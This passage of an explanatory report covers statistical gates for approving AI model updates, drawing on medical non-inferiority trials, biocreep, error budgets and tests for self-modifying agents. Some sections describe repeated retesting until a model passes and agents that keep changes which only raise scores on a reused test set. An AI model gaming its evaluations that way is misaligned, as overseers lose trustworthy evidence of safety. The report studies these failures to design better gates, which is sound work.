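An unnecessary correction makes it much harder for a safe candidate to pass. When the error level was divided by 32, the safe candidate never passed with 512 examples per category.

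Loosening the tests would also let more safe candidates through. The FDA rejects this for drugs that must succeed on two outcomes. Some people had suggested testing each at 6% or 7% instead of 5%, but the agency considers both outcomes essential and wants full evidence for each. The acceptable solution is a larger test. To have a 90% chance of passing all K categories, a candidate that is as safe as the reference model can fail each test at most 10%/K of the time. With a harm rate of 2%, a margin of one percentage point and unpaired data, the formula from the second section gives:

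| Categories | Required chance of passing each | Prompts per category | Total prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| 8 | 98.75% | 6,900 | 55,000 |
| 32 | 99.7% | 8,600 | 276,000 |

The number of prompts needed per category only doubles as the number of categories grows from one to 32. Most of the increase in total prompts comes from giving each category its own set. Grading the same responses for several harms would reduce that total. It can also make results in different categories rise and fall together, which makes safe candidates more likely to pass. In the simulation with 32 categories and 512 examples each, the safe candidate passed 63% of the time when the categories shared half of their random variation and 96% when they shared all of it.

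Rejecting most safe candidates also raises the share of approved models that are too harmful. The 2.5% is the chance that an unacceptable candidate passes, and Zhang and colleagues stress that it does not directly measure the share of released models that are harmful. Suppose 80 of 100 candidates are barely unacceptable and 20 are safe. About two of the harmful ones pass. If safe candidates pass 24% of the time, about five of them pass as well, so almost 30% of the released models are too harmful. If the test is large enough for 90% of safe candidates to pass, the share falls to 10%.

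### Trying many candidates on the same test

Developers rarely produce just one candidate. They may save dozens of versions during training or mix old and new versions in different proportions. If they run all of these through the gate and release any that passes, each version is another chance for a false release.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were all slightly worse than the margin allowed, testing each on 2,048 examples at an error level of 5%. At least one candidate passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the error level by 100 reduced this to 3.0%. The simulated candidates were independent, but neighbouring versions from one training run tend to pass or fail together, so the real problem is probably smaller. Even 20 independent candidates exactly at the margin, each tested at a 2.5% level, would produce at least one false release about 40% of the time.

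There are three remedies:

- **A frozen candidate.** The developer compares as many versions as it likes on development data, picks one, and tests only that one on new prompts. The test keeps its full error level.
- **A split error level.** The developer fixes a list of candidates and divides the 2.5% among them. With five candidates, each could get 0.5%, or a favourite could get 1.5% and the others 0.25% each. The developer can release any candidate that passes at its own level.
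- **A fixed testing order.** The developer lists the candidates in order before seeing the test results. It tests them one by one at the full 2.5%, stops at the first failure, and can release any that passed before it.

The fixed order works because a harmful candidate can be released only if the first harmful one on the list passes, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. However, one unlucky failure near the top rules out every candidate below it. Splitting the 2.5% level among the candidates avoids this but requires more data. With five candidates at 0.5% each, the test needs about 40% more prompts than a test of a single candidate. Freezing one candidate is simplest and suits a developer with good development data and no reason to keep several options open.

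The same problem arises if the developer repairs a failed candidate and tests it again on the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues treat the repaired version as a new attempt, which needs either new test data or a plan for repeated testing made in advance. Otherwise the developer can keep adjusting the model until it passes that particular test.

### What happened on real data

In their digits experiments, Zhang and colleagues used small networks and treated each of the ten digits as a category. In one experiment, they continued training on only five of the digits, which reduced overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. In the other, they continued training on all ten, and accuracy rose to 95.9%. In both, they blended the old and updated networks, chose the most promising blend on development data and put it through the gate. They ran each experiment five times, and the gate rejected the blend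 in all ten runs, so they kept the old model each time.

No candidate could have passed this test. The margin let a candidate be up to three percentage points less accurate than the old model, but with only about 36 test examples per digit, the statistical bound allowed for an error of about 41 points. A candidate therefore had to score about 38 points higher than the old model, which was impossible because the old model was already right more than 90% of the time. Reducing the allowance for error to three points would take about 6,658 examples per digit.

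Their bound is unusually cautious because it does not account for how often the two models agree. If the models' results differed on 5% of examples, the paired formula from the second section would require about 580 examples per digit. That is far fewer than 6,658 but still 16 times as many as they had. The evidence that good updates can pass this gate therefore comes only from simulations. A developer with many protected categories should calculate the required test size before training a candidate, because it may not yet have enough examples to test some categories properly.

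### The BRIDGE acceptance gate

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, describes a gate that needs no additional labelled data. It addresses the problem of choosing the best of many updates and then judging it on the same data, which makes the chosen update look better than it is. In its standard form for yes-or-no predictions, the gate works as follows:

1. It divides 1,800 labelled examples into three equal parts.
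2. It picks the best of 173 possible updates using two of the parts and measures that update's gain on the third. It does this three times, so each part serves once as the judge.
3. It combines the three results and resamples them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies.
4. It accepts an update if the gain exceeds 0.5 points in at least about 95% of the resamples. It then makes the final choice of update using all 1,800 examples.

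Sunaryono compares BRIDGE with the common practice of accepting any update that improves the validation score. An accepted update counts as a false improvement if it brings no gain on data that neither method has used. Under the common practice, 38–64% of accepted updates with a validation gain of half a point or less were false improvements, depending on the collection of datasets. For validation gains above two points, the share was 0–4%.

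The clinical evaluation replayed 2,400 decisions on 12 prediction tasks, using existing medical records and health surveys from six sources. The main measure was net benefit, with one correctly identified patient worth four false alarms. Under the common practice, 20.0% of accepted updates were false improvements. BRIDGE accepted 1,199 updates and none was a false improvement, but the published counts imply that it also rejected about a third of the real improvements.

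These results are weaker than they look because all the false improvements came from two of the six sources, and the difference between the methods is not statistically significant when the sources are the unit of analysis (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks, using a different measure, had failed its preset criterion. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to patients with and without the condition, the common practice already produced only 0.3% false improvements, compared with 0.4% under BRIDGE.

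The accepted updates also show why proving a gain on one measure is not enough. For every 1,000 patients, they correctly identified about 91 more people and raised 197 more false alarms, so the number of patients flagged rose from 98 to 386. This may be a good trade if missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, but a hospital might not have the staff to follow up so many patients. Under the joint rule, the false-alarm rate could be a protected category with its own margin.

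BRIDGE is therefore most relevant to the second condition of the joint rule, proving a gain in helpfulness. It is less suitable for the safety tests because the resampling does not repeat the choice of update, so its 5% cut-off does not guarantee a 5% error rate. Sunaryono tested it only on models for tabular data and left large language models to future work.

### Guardrail metrics in online experiments

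Spotify already applies the joint rule to changes in its app, with guardrail metrics in place of harm categories. The full version that Schultzberg and colleagues describe also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that the experiment pass quality checks, such as whether users were divided between the two versions in the planned proportions. The first of these requirements resembles the no-detected-harm rule, but it doesn't weaken the test here because it can only block more changes, and the guardrails must still be proven non-inferior.

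Relying only on a test for significant worsening is riskier. Spotify's *Better Product Decisions with Guardrail Metrics* describes a guardrail, offered to customers of the company's testing platform, that blocks a change only if the metric gets significantly worse. These guardrails do not increase the number of users an experiment needs, because they do not require evidence that the metric is unharmed. Skipping that evidence may be reasonable when the metric is podcast listening, but not when it measures a serious harm.

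Schultzberg analysed 1,296 recent Spotify experiments, which included 1,840 comparisons between a change and the existing version. The median experiment had two success metrics and four guardrails. With the correction for several success metrics, 23.1% of comparisons met the conditions for shipping, while 32.3% would have met them without it. Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?* reports that 42% of experiments are rolled back after a guardrail gets worse.

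Some of the experiments had no success metrics because the team had already decided to ship the change and only wanted to check that it did no damage. An AI developer could use this version of the rule for a candidate with an obvious advantage that needs no test, such as a lower running cost. The developer should be more careful about copying Spotify's data collection, because an online experiment measures the effect on real users, and any harm it detects has already happened to some of them.

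### Should one category be able to block a release?

A strict veto can block a large gain because of a trivial loss. In *Enmo Safety* (2026), a gate without a margin at first rejected an update because a missing test result raised the rate of unsafe responses from 1 in 90 to 1 in 89.

Margins exist to keep a trivial loss from blocking a valuable candidate, and the developer can make them wider for milder harms. If such a loss still blocks the candidate, either the margin was stricter than the harm justified or the test was too small to show that the loss was trivial.

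The decision is harder when a candidate greatly reduces one harm but exceeds the margin on another. It might halve the rate of dangerous medical advice but give more help to stalkers. Total harm could fall, which is a serious argument for releasing it. But the people at risk from stalkers are mostly not the people who benefit from better medical advice, and averaging across harms would not protect them. A veto is justified for harms like this. For milder harms, the developer can combine several into one category and let them offset each other. The FDA's advice on combined outcomes suggests a sensible limit, which is to combine only harms of similar seriousness. Combining mild harms also reduces the number of tests that a safe candidate could fail.

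The margins also allow a candidate to pass when it is slightly worse in every category. Zhang and colleagues suggest testing the overall result as an additional requirement. This needs no correction of the error level, because the candidate must pass this test as well as the others. The overall test can have a much narrower margin because it uses all the prompts. In the example with 32 categories, the 276,000 prompts would allow a margin of about 0.12 percentage points for the overall harm rate, instead of 1 point.

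A set of categories can't cover harms that nobody thought to list. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes that, before the test, the developer commit to a description of the inputs on which the update is supposed to change the model's behaviour. The test then measures how much the behaviour has changed on all other inputs, which doesn't require knowing which changes are harmful. This could work well for a narrow update, such as a correction to the model's tax advice. It is less useful for a new general-purpose model, which is supposed to behave differently on almost all inputs.

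## How chained comparisons can lower the standard in medicine

Drug C can be non-inferior to drug B, and B to drug A, even when C is worse than A by more than the allowed margin, because each comparison permits a small loss. Suppose the margin is ten percentage points and A cures 90% of patients, B 84% and C 78%. B is within the margin of A, and C is within the margin of B, but C is 12 points worse than A. This gradual decline, called biocreep, can go unnoticed if each trial compares a new drug only with the latest one, because nobody tests C against A.

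In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) describe biocreep as a real risk for the newest class of migraine-prevention drugs, which includes several approved drugs with similar but not identical effects.

### How fast a chain can decline

Suppose a reference model has a harm rate of 1%, the margin is half a percentage point, and each candidate that passes becomes the next reference model. If each candidate's harm rate is the full half point higher than its reference's, the harm rate reaches 6% after ten releases.

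That outcome is possible but very unlikely. A candidate that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the developer would have to test about 40 on average to get one release, and about 400 to get ten.

Candidates with smaller losses pass much more often. If the test is large enough to pass 90% of candidates that are as safe as the reference, the margin is 3.24 standard errors, and a candidate passes if it is estimated to be at most 1.28 standard errors worse than the reference. A candidate that loses half the margin is 1.62 standard errors worse, and it passes about 37% of the time. If the developer tests five such candidates independently, at least one passes about 90% of the time.

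| True loss at each step | Chance that one candidate passes | Chance that at least one of five passes | Harm rate after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points (the full margin) | 2.5% | 12% | 6% |
| 0.25 points | 37% | 90% | 3.5% |
| 0.1 points | 74% | Over 99% | 2% |

The test results would hide much of this decline. A candidate that is truly 0.25 points worse passes only if its measured difference happens to be below about 0.2 points, and the candidates that pass have an average measured difference of about 0.09. The ten recorded differences would add up to a rise of 0.9 points, when the true rise is 2.5.

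Whether safety declines along a chain depends on which candidates are tested. Suppose each candidate is either 0.25 points safer than its reference model or 0.25 points more harmful. Almost all of the safer ones pass, and so do 37% of the more harmful ones. The harm rate then rises over time only if more than about 73% of candidates are more harmful.

### Origins of the concern

*Non-inferiority trials* by D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003) describes biocreep, in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next generation of trials, and so on, until the comparators are no better than a placebo. Later papers usually cite this description. D'Agostino and colleagues considered biocreep a real possibility but easy to prevent by always using the best available treatment as the comparator. The FDA was already advising drug makers in 1992 to consult it about their comparators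 to avoid biocreep, according to *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Government Accountability Office.

In antibiotic trials, the FDA had for some time accepted wider margins when existing drugs had lower cure rates: 10 percentage points for cure rates above 90%, 15 points for rates between 80% and 90%, and 20 points for rates below 80%. If each new antibiotic had been worse than the last by the full margin, the cure rate would have fallen from 95% to 85%, then 70%, then 50%. By 2003 the FDA had abandoned this scale and was informally recommending a margin of 10 points throughout, a change that D'Agostino and colleagues attribute to its concern about this kind of decline, known as biocreep. Drug companies objected to the cost of the larger trials this required. With a success rate of 70%, cutting the margin from 15 points to 10 raises the number of patients needed from about 400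 to about 900.

Fleming (2007), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, attributed the problem mostly to wide margins. Suppose the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients and a trial of 300 patients uses a 15-point margin. A new drug can pass even if its cure rate in the trial is 5.9 points lower. A drug that is truly ten points worse, leaving 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%, has an 18% chance of passing. Fleming warned that two or three generations of such trials could bring ineffective drugs to market. In response to the objection about cost, Fleming noted that if a new antibiotic is truly three points better than the old one, a trial with a ten-point margin needs only 374 patients for a 90% chance of success.

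Fleming's main example is a series of antifungal drugs for patients with a fever and too few white blood cells:

1. Regulators approved amphotericin B in the 1970s on the basis of trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit.
2. A newer form of the drug, liposomal amphotericin B, matched it in a non-inferiority trial. Both succeeded in 49% of patients.
3. Voriconazole then succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for liposomal amphotericin B. The 95% confidence interval for the shortfall ran from 0.1 to 12 points.

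In 2001, an FDA advisory committee judged the evidence for voriconazole inadequate. With a margin of 15 or 20 points, voriconazole would have passed, and a fourth drug could then have been compared with it.

This is a weaker example of biocreep than it first appears, because the chain had no reliable starting point and nobody knows how much benefit there was to lose. The success rate of liposomal amphotericin B also differed greatly between the two trials, which used different definitions of a persistent fever. Fleming's other examples have a similar problem. After generations of non-inferiority trials, the FDA had approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each of three conditions: ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. Some of these drugs may not help patients, but ear infections and sinusitis often clear up without treatment, so the earliest drugs may not have helped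 much either.

### A simulation of ten trials in a row

Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of trials to find out what makes a chain end with a useless drug. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of a drug that worked. Patients on the placebo suffered the event being studied, such as death, at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials of new drugs followed, each with 500 patients per group.

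A new drug won approval if the trial showed, by the synthesis method, that it kept at least half of the comparator's benefit. If it also appeared to work better than the comparator, it became the comparator for the next trial. The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times and counted the runs in which an ineffective drug, defined as one with a ratio of 1.10 or less, won approval.

The table gives the results for two kinds of new drug. The "slightly weaker" drugs had an average ratio of 1.36 and the "much weaker" ones 1.17. Each trial ended after either 100 or 500 events.

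| Comparator's effect from trial to trial | Slightly weaker drugs, 100 events | Slightly weaker drugs, 500 events | Much weaker drugs, 100 events | Much weaker drugs, 500 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6% | 0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Varies at random | 1.4% | 0.4% | 13.3% | 3.5% |
| Falls steadily | 1.9% | 1.3% | 16.3% | 10.2% |

When the comparator's effect stayed constant, ineffective drugs rarely won approval. In the scenario with slightly weaker drugs and 100 events, the median ratio for the standard treatment was still 1.50 after all eleven trials. This is partly because a drug in the simulation had to look better than the comparator to replace it, as D'Agostino and colleagues advised.

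Approval rates hardly changed, however, when Everson-Stewart and Emerson chose as the comparator whichever approved drug would give an ineffective new drug the best chance of approval. Drugs approved late in a chain tend to have inflated estimates of their benefit, which makes them easy to match. But those estimates are also more uncertain, and the analysis makes a new drug harder to approve when the comparator's benefit is uncertain.

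The results were worse when the constancy assumption failed. To model this, Everson-Stewart and Emerson assumed that the drugs worked only in some patients, and that the share of such patients in the trials fell from 95% to 45% over the chain. This could happen if patients who respond well to an existing drug stop volunteering for research. An ineffective drug was then approved in up to 16.3% of repetitions. Larger trials helped much less than in the other scenarios, because enrolling more patients reduces random error but does not correct an outdated estimate of the comparator's benefit.

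The synthesis method may cause some of this damage. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) notes that the traditional synthesis method limits false approvals only if the comparator's effect is constant. Everson-Stewart and Emerson expected the more cautious fixed-margin method to let fewer ineffective drugs through but to reject more good ones.

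They also simulated researchers who treat the estimate of the comparator's benefit as exact. In the worst scenario, where the comparator's effect was also falling, ineffective drugs won approval in 48% of repetitions and harmful ones in 36%.

Even with a correct analysis, the standard still declined when each new drug was modelled on the current standard and tended to be slightly worse. In one scenario where the comparator's effect was falling, no ineffective drugs won approval when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed. When that average instead followed just below the current standard, the figure rose to 23.3%. Chains were often safer when new drugs varied widely in quality, because an occasional excellent drug raised the standard for those that followed.

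### Why an overestimated first drug does damage

Everson-Stewart and Emerson examined the scenario with slightly weaker drugs, 100 events per trial and a steadily falling effect. In the 19 repetitions where an ineffective drug won approval, the first trial had overestimated the first drug's effect by more than usual. The drug's estimated ratio was typically about 1.93, compared with 1.74 in the other repetitions and a true value of 1.5.

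The overestimate matters because the margin is a share of the estimated benefit. Leaving aside the allowance for statistical uncertainty, the calculation is as follows:

- **With the correct estimate of 1.5,** a new drug may lose half the benefit, which is a factor of √1.5 = 1.22. Its own ratio is then at least 1.5 / 1.22 = 1.22, so it still works.
- **With the inflated estimate of 1.93,** the permitted loss is a factor of √1.93 = 1.39. The new drug's true ratio can then be as low as 1.5 / 1.39 = 1.08, which counts as ineffective.

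Later trials do not correct the overestimate of the first drug's benefit. Each new drug's benefit is estimated by combining its measured performance against the comparator with the comparator's own estimated benefit, so the overestimate carries over to every later drug. Ineffective drugs therefore tended to appear late, with the first typically in the ninth of the eleven trials and never before the fifth.

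### Counting partial losses

A drug can lose much of the standard treatment's benefit and still be better than a placebo. Everson-Stewart and Emerson did not count such a drug as ineffective. However, *A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (Odem-Davis and Fleming, 2015) defined biocreep as the approval of drugs with meaningfully less benefit. Its example is pneumonia, where giving patients an antibiotic that is clearly less effective than the best one available would harm them.

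Suppose half of patients recover without treatment and the best antibiotic cures 90%. A new antibiotic that cures 72% is far better than a placebo, but it leaves 28 patients in every 100 uncured instead of 10. If a new drug has to keep three-quarters of the best antibiotic's benefit over no treatment, it must cure at least 80%, and this one falls well short.

Under this definition, Odem-Davis and Fleming found that the risk may be high even if the comparator's effect is constant. They identified three causes that researchers can address: the choice of comparator, the margin, and bias in the estimate of the comparator's benefit.

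The two simulations contradict each other less than they seem to. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's scenario with slightly weaker drugs, a constant effect and 100 events, ineffective drugs were approved in only 0.6% of repetitions. But about 5% of the approved drugs had lost more than half of the first drug's benefit, or roughly one such drug for every ten repetitions. The stricter definition is better for serious diseases, for the same ethical reason that the FDA kept M2.

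Real trials may also give less protection than the simulated ones, in which every drug had to keep half of the comparator's benefit. Tsui, Rehal and colleagues (2019) checked 162 trials in leading medical journals for this safeguard and found that most lacked it (*Most noninferiority trials were not designed to preserve active comparator treatment effects*).

### Evidence from real drugs

If new treatments were usually worse than their comparators, the results of non-inferiority trials should tend to favour the comparators. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched for the results of registered trials and found them for 63 of the 74 that had finished. To their surprise, the average result favoured the new treatment, and they concluded that biocreep was not imminent, at least on average.

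This is good evidence against a general decline in medicine, but weaker evidence about any particular disease, because the study pooled separate trials from many fields and did not follow chains of drugs. Treatments for sinusitis, for example, could have steadily worsened even if treatments across medicine improved on average. Beryl and Vach still saw a risk that worse treatments would win approval, and advised choosing margins carefully.

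GAO's review covered the drugs the FDA had considered. Four Democrats in Congress and the Republican senator Charles Grassley had asked for it, according to Pink Sheet's *GAO to report on non-inferiority trials*. They mentioned the antibiotic Ketek, whose label had recently changed after reports of liver damage, and asked what the FDA was doing to prevent biocreep.

GAO examined 175 applications for new drugs submitted between fiscal years 2002 and 2009. Of these, 43 included non-inferiority trials, and the FDA approved 18 based mainly on such trials. Twelve of the 18 were for antibiotics and other drugs against infections. The margins were mostly between 5% and 20%, most often 10%.

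Some of the comparators had themselves been approved through comparison with another active drug, which is how a chain forms. But FDA officials told GAO that later trials would most likely keep using the original comparator unless the newer drug had proved superior to it. The FDA had also reviewed nearly all the comparators in the main trials behind the 18 approvals and judged them appropriate.

The GAO's review found no evidence of biocreep, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO issues report on non inferiority studies finds no evidence of biocreep* (2010). Psychiatric News' *FDA Reviews Use of Controversial Clinical Trials Design* gives a slightly different account, in which the review found that the FDA had minimised the potential for biocreep.

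The second wording is closer to what GAO could establish. GAO says that without a placebo group, nobody can measure how close a new drug's effect is to a placebo's or tell whether biocreep has occurred. Its review could therefore show that the FDA took sensible precautions, but not that they had worked. Twelve of the 18 approvals also relied at least partly on surrogate outcomes, such as laboratory measurements, instead of direct evidence that patients felt better or lived longer. The experts who commented on this told GAO that combining surrogate outcomes with non-inferiority trials makes a drug's true benefit more uncertain.

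A wide margin does not always lead to a large loss of effectiveness. In one of the 18 cases, the FDA considered the 15% margin for the antifungal drug Noxafil poorly justified, but Noxafil proved superior to its comparator in one trial and was at most 3% less effective in the other.

### When biocreep is likely

Biocreep can happen only if the comparator changes. If every new drug has to come within ten points of the same original drug, the twentieth can fall no further below the original than the first could, apart from the occasional false approval. The practice that FDA officials described to GAO is therefore a strong safeguard. The same problem can arise when researchers shorten a course of treatment in stages, testing each length only against the last one that passed. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* avoids this by testing all the lengths in a single trial.

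Changing the comparator does little damage if the replacement is better, the margin preserves most of the benefit and the comparator works as well as it used to. The standard can fall when new products tend to be slightly worse than the ones they replace and the margins are wide enough for them to pass. Heart stents and artificial valves may be an example. Leening and Mahmoud found that trials comparing products from different manufacturers often allowed the complication rate to rise by more than half, although the new product had no clear advantage. If three successive products each raised the rate by 50%, complications would be about 3.4 times as common.

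Poorly run trials make it easier for a worse drug to pass at each step. Mo and colleagues warn that when patients switch treatments, an inferior drug can become the standard of care, which makes the next trial easier to pass. If 10% of patients switch, the chance that two unacceptable drugs tested in a row both pass rises from 1 in 1,600 to between 1 in 100 and 1 in 160.

Lev and colleagues propose basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo-controlled trials, not just on its result in a later comparison with another drug. This limits the total loss as long as the old trials still describe how well the comparator works. Fleming gives the example of vancomycin, an antibiotic whose old trials no longer describe how well it works in patients whose bacteria have become resistant to it.

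## Controlling decline over a long series of model updates

A developer that has kept its first model can run it again on today's prompts and compare it directly with the newest candidate, which is rarely possible in medicine.

Decline is also more likely in software because updates are cheap as well as frequent, and because the developer sees each test result before making the next candidate and can repeat whatever kind of change passed last time.

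Over a long series of updates, permitted losses can add up, as they do in chains of drug trials. Mistakes can add up too, because every test carries a small risk of a false release. The choice of comparison model controls the losses, and an error budget controls the mistakes.

### Four policies for approving updates

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied both problems. Until 2019, the FDA had approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. That year it proposed letting manufacturers agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then update their products without further review. The proposal did not specify the procedure, so Feng and colleagues compared several.

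Their simulated software decides whether a patient has a disease. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients it detects, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update is acceptable if it is non-inferior on both measures and better on at least one. The four main policies are:

- Latest version: the update must be acceptable compared with the version now in use, at an error level of 5%.
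- First version: the update must be acceptable compared with the original product, also at 5%.
- All versions, fixed budget: the update must be acceptable compared with every version approved so far, and all the tests share a limited error budget.
- All versions, earned budget: the same, but the budget grows when an update proves to be a real improvement.

The first simulation used a margin of five percentage points. Each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points (half the margin) and raised the other by 1.25 points (a quarter of the margin), alternating which measure fell. Two such updates in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points. The table shows the average results after 200 rounds.

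| Policy | Updates approved | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 8.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| First version | 1.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| All versions, fixed budget | 1.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |
| All versions, earned budget | 0.9 | 77.7% | 78.2% |
| No updates | 0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Under the latest-version policy, performance fell by about seven points on each measure, even though the tests produced no statistical errors. Every update really was acceptable compared with the one before it, so larger tests would not have prevented the decline.

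The other policies usually stopped after one update. The second update was still well within the margin of the original on both measures, but it was no longer better on either, so it failed the requirement to improve something. An AI developer can't count on this protection if the required improvement is in helpfulness. Each model in a series could meet the requirement by getting better at programming, even as the models became steadily less safe. Only the safety margin, measured from an early model, would stop the series.

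### How the first version can be too easy to beat

In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternately worsened for ten rounds and improved for ten. The original product was poor, with a sensitivity and specificity of 69.7%. The final product scored 74.9% on both measures under the first-version policy, compared with 80.1% under the latest-version policy and 79.9% under the two budgeted policies.

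The first-version policy did badly because almost every later proposal was better than the original. It approved 42 updates on average, including many that were worse than the version they replaced. Feng and colleagues note that a manufacturer might still defend this policy, because the law requires only that a product be better than going without it.

The latest-version policy did best here because proposals in the declining phases got worse on both measures and therefore failed. It is weak against a series of small trade-offs, which a developer may make unintentionally, for instance by gradually making the model cheaper to run.

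Being careful also delays good updates. In another simulation, every proposal was four points better than the approved version on both measures. All the policies that allowed updates reached about 80% by the end, but the budgeted policies got there later. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 77.1% under the latest-version policy, 75.7% with an earned budget and 75.3% with a fixed one. The improvements still arrived because a developer that keeps improving its product eventually has an update good enough to pass even a strict test.

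### Spending and earning back an error budget

An error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals. Feng and colleagues call an approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version. Each test uses an amount of the budget equal to its error level, whether or not the update passes. In their simulations, the budget was 0.2 expected bad approvals in any window of 15 rounds.

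Suppose an AI developer has a budget of 10% for any four consecutive tests:

1. It runs the first test at an error level of 4%, which leaves 6%.
2. It runs the second at 3% and the third at 2%, which leaves 1%.
3. It runs the fourth at 1% and has nothing left.
4. The first test then drops out of the four-test window, so its 4% becomes available for the fifth test.

If the window never ended, the developer would have no budget for a fifth test and could never approve another update. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the Greek letter they use for the error level. A shorter window avoids it but provides weaker protection, because the budget limits mistakes only within each window. A developer could still make many mistakes over the years.

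Under the earned-budget policy, a version that proves superior to the previous benchmark becomes the new benchmark, and each new benchmark in the window adds another 10% to the total. If the third update in the example becomes a benchmark, the total rises to 20%. The developer has used 9%, so 11% remains for the fourth test.

Feng and colleagues do not reward ordinary approvals, because a manufacturer could otherwise switch back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable compared with the other and collect a reward for each switch.

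The earned budget suits products where occasional setbacks are tolerable as long as quality rises on average. For serious harms, a developer should keep a fixed budget, because a real reduction in bad medical advice does not justify a higher risk of releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

### One budget for an unlimited series

A developer can also make a single budget last for any number of updates by giving each test a smaller share than the one before. Balachandran proves that this works even if the developer designs each update after seeing all the earlier results. Each test should use fresh data. The share for the kth test can be proportional to 1/k².

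*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar schedule, in which test k gets the total budget divided by k(k + 1). With a total of 5%, the first test gets the usual 2.5%. The table applies this schedule to a non-inferiority test that starts with 90% power.

| Test | Error level | Chance that an equally safe candidate passes if the test stays the same size | Test size needed to keep that chance at 90% |
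|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 90% | 1 × |
| 3rd | 0.42% | 73% | 1.5 × |
| 10th | 0.045% | 47% | 2 × |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 12% | 3.1 × |

A test of fixed size will eventually reject almost every good candidate. Wu and colleagues calculate that one of their tests, capped at 512 observations, had a 28.7% chance of detecting a small improvement at an error level of 5%, but only a 4.6% chance at the level allotted to the tenth test. The required size grows slowly, however, and a company that releases a few models a year could double its test by the tenth model. Enlarging the test is much harder for a system that automatically tests hundreds of changes.

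The shared budget rules out a long run of mistaken verdicts, but only when each model is compared with its immediate predecessor. It therefore doesn't rule out biocreep, although Balachandran describes it as doing so. With a tolerance of one percentage point, ten updates that are each truly 0.3 points worse than the previous model could all pass without a mistaken verdict, and the last model would be three points worse than the original.

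### When the test population changes

The guarantees so far assume that how the new version compares with the old one doesn't change over time. Feng and colleagues also simulated proposals that were worse on average but looked better at certain moments. The fixed-budget policy approved some of them, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for a manufacturer that never updated its product. An AI developer could make the same mistake by approving a candidate that resists current jailbreaks but is weaker against later ones.

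*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) replaces the fixed policy with one that adapts. The method gives more weight to approval strategies that would have worked well on recent data, drawing on many strategies that range from very cautious to very optimistic. It can also blend several approved versions instead of choosing one.

The main safeguard is that the software may decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. Feng proves that if conditions change gradually enough, the average loss per prediction is at most this penalty plus a non-inferiority margin. In simulations, the method learned to decline more often when performance drops were common and to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

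This guarantee does not depend on how good the previous version was, so it cannot weaken with each update. However, it covers only the average over the whole period, so several good months could offset a very harmful one. The method also needs a steady supply of cases with known correct answers. For a chat model, declining to predict might mean passing the conversation to a person. That is feasible for medical software, but hardly for a service with millions of users.

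### Gates for agents that modify themselves

The same problem arises much faster when an AI agent rewrites its own instructions, memory or tools. The agent can propose hundreds of changes in one run, and it usually keeps any change that raises its score on a small set of test problems, often the same set every time.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how badly this works. In one experiment, small Qwen2.5 models solved school mathematics problems, with no large improvement available. The agents still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of those changes brought no gain on fresh problems. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

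PACE replaces the usual rule with a paired test that works like a series of bets. It counts only the problems on which exactly one of the two versions is right:

1. The calculation starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. The stake grows by half whenever only the new version is right, and shrinks by half whenever only the old one is.
3. The agent adopts the change if the stake reaches 20.

The agent adopts a new version once its bets have turned 1 into 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins if there is one loss. If the new version is no better, the bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the agent checks. With this rule, agents adopted less than one change per run when none of the proposed changes was an improvement. When ZayxShawn planted one large improvement among the proposals, the agents adopted only that one.

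The 5% limit applies to each change, so an agent that tries 1,000 useless changes could adopt as many as 50. ZayxShawn tried a correction for the whole run but dropped it because it sometimes missed the real improvement.

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of ever adopting a change that brings no improvement, across the whole series of updates. They adapt the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful, by replacing the proof with a statistical test. In one demonstration, they gave an image classifier two further rounds of training. The first update was 11.9 points more accurate on fresh data and passed the test. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it failed the test because the gain disappeared on fresh data.

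A budget for the whole run is less attractive when changes are mostly harmless. In four simulated settings, it reduced the share of runs with at least one mistaken change from 3.4–4.0% to about 0.2%, but final performance was lower in all four. Almost all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence from each test has a fixed maximum strength, the expected number of changes the system will ever adopt is finite.

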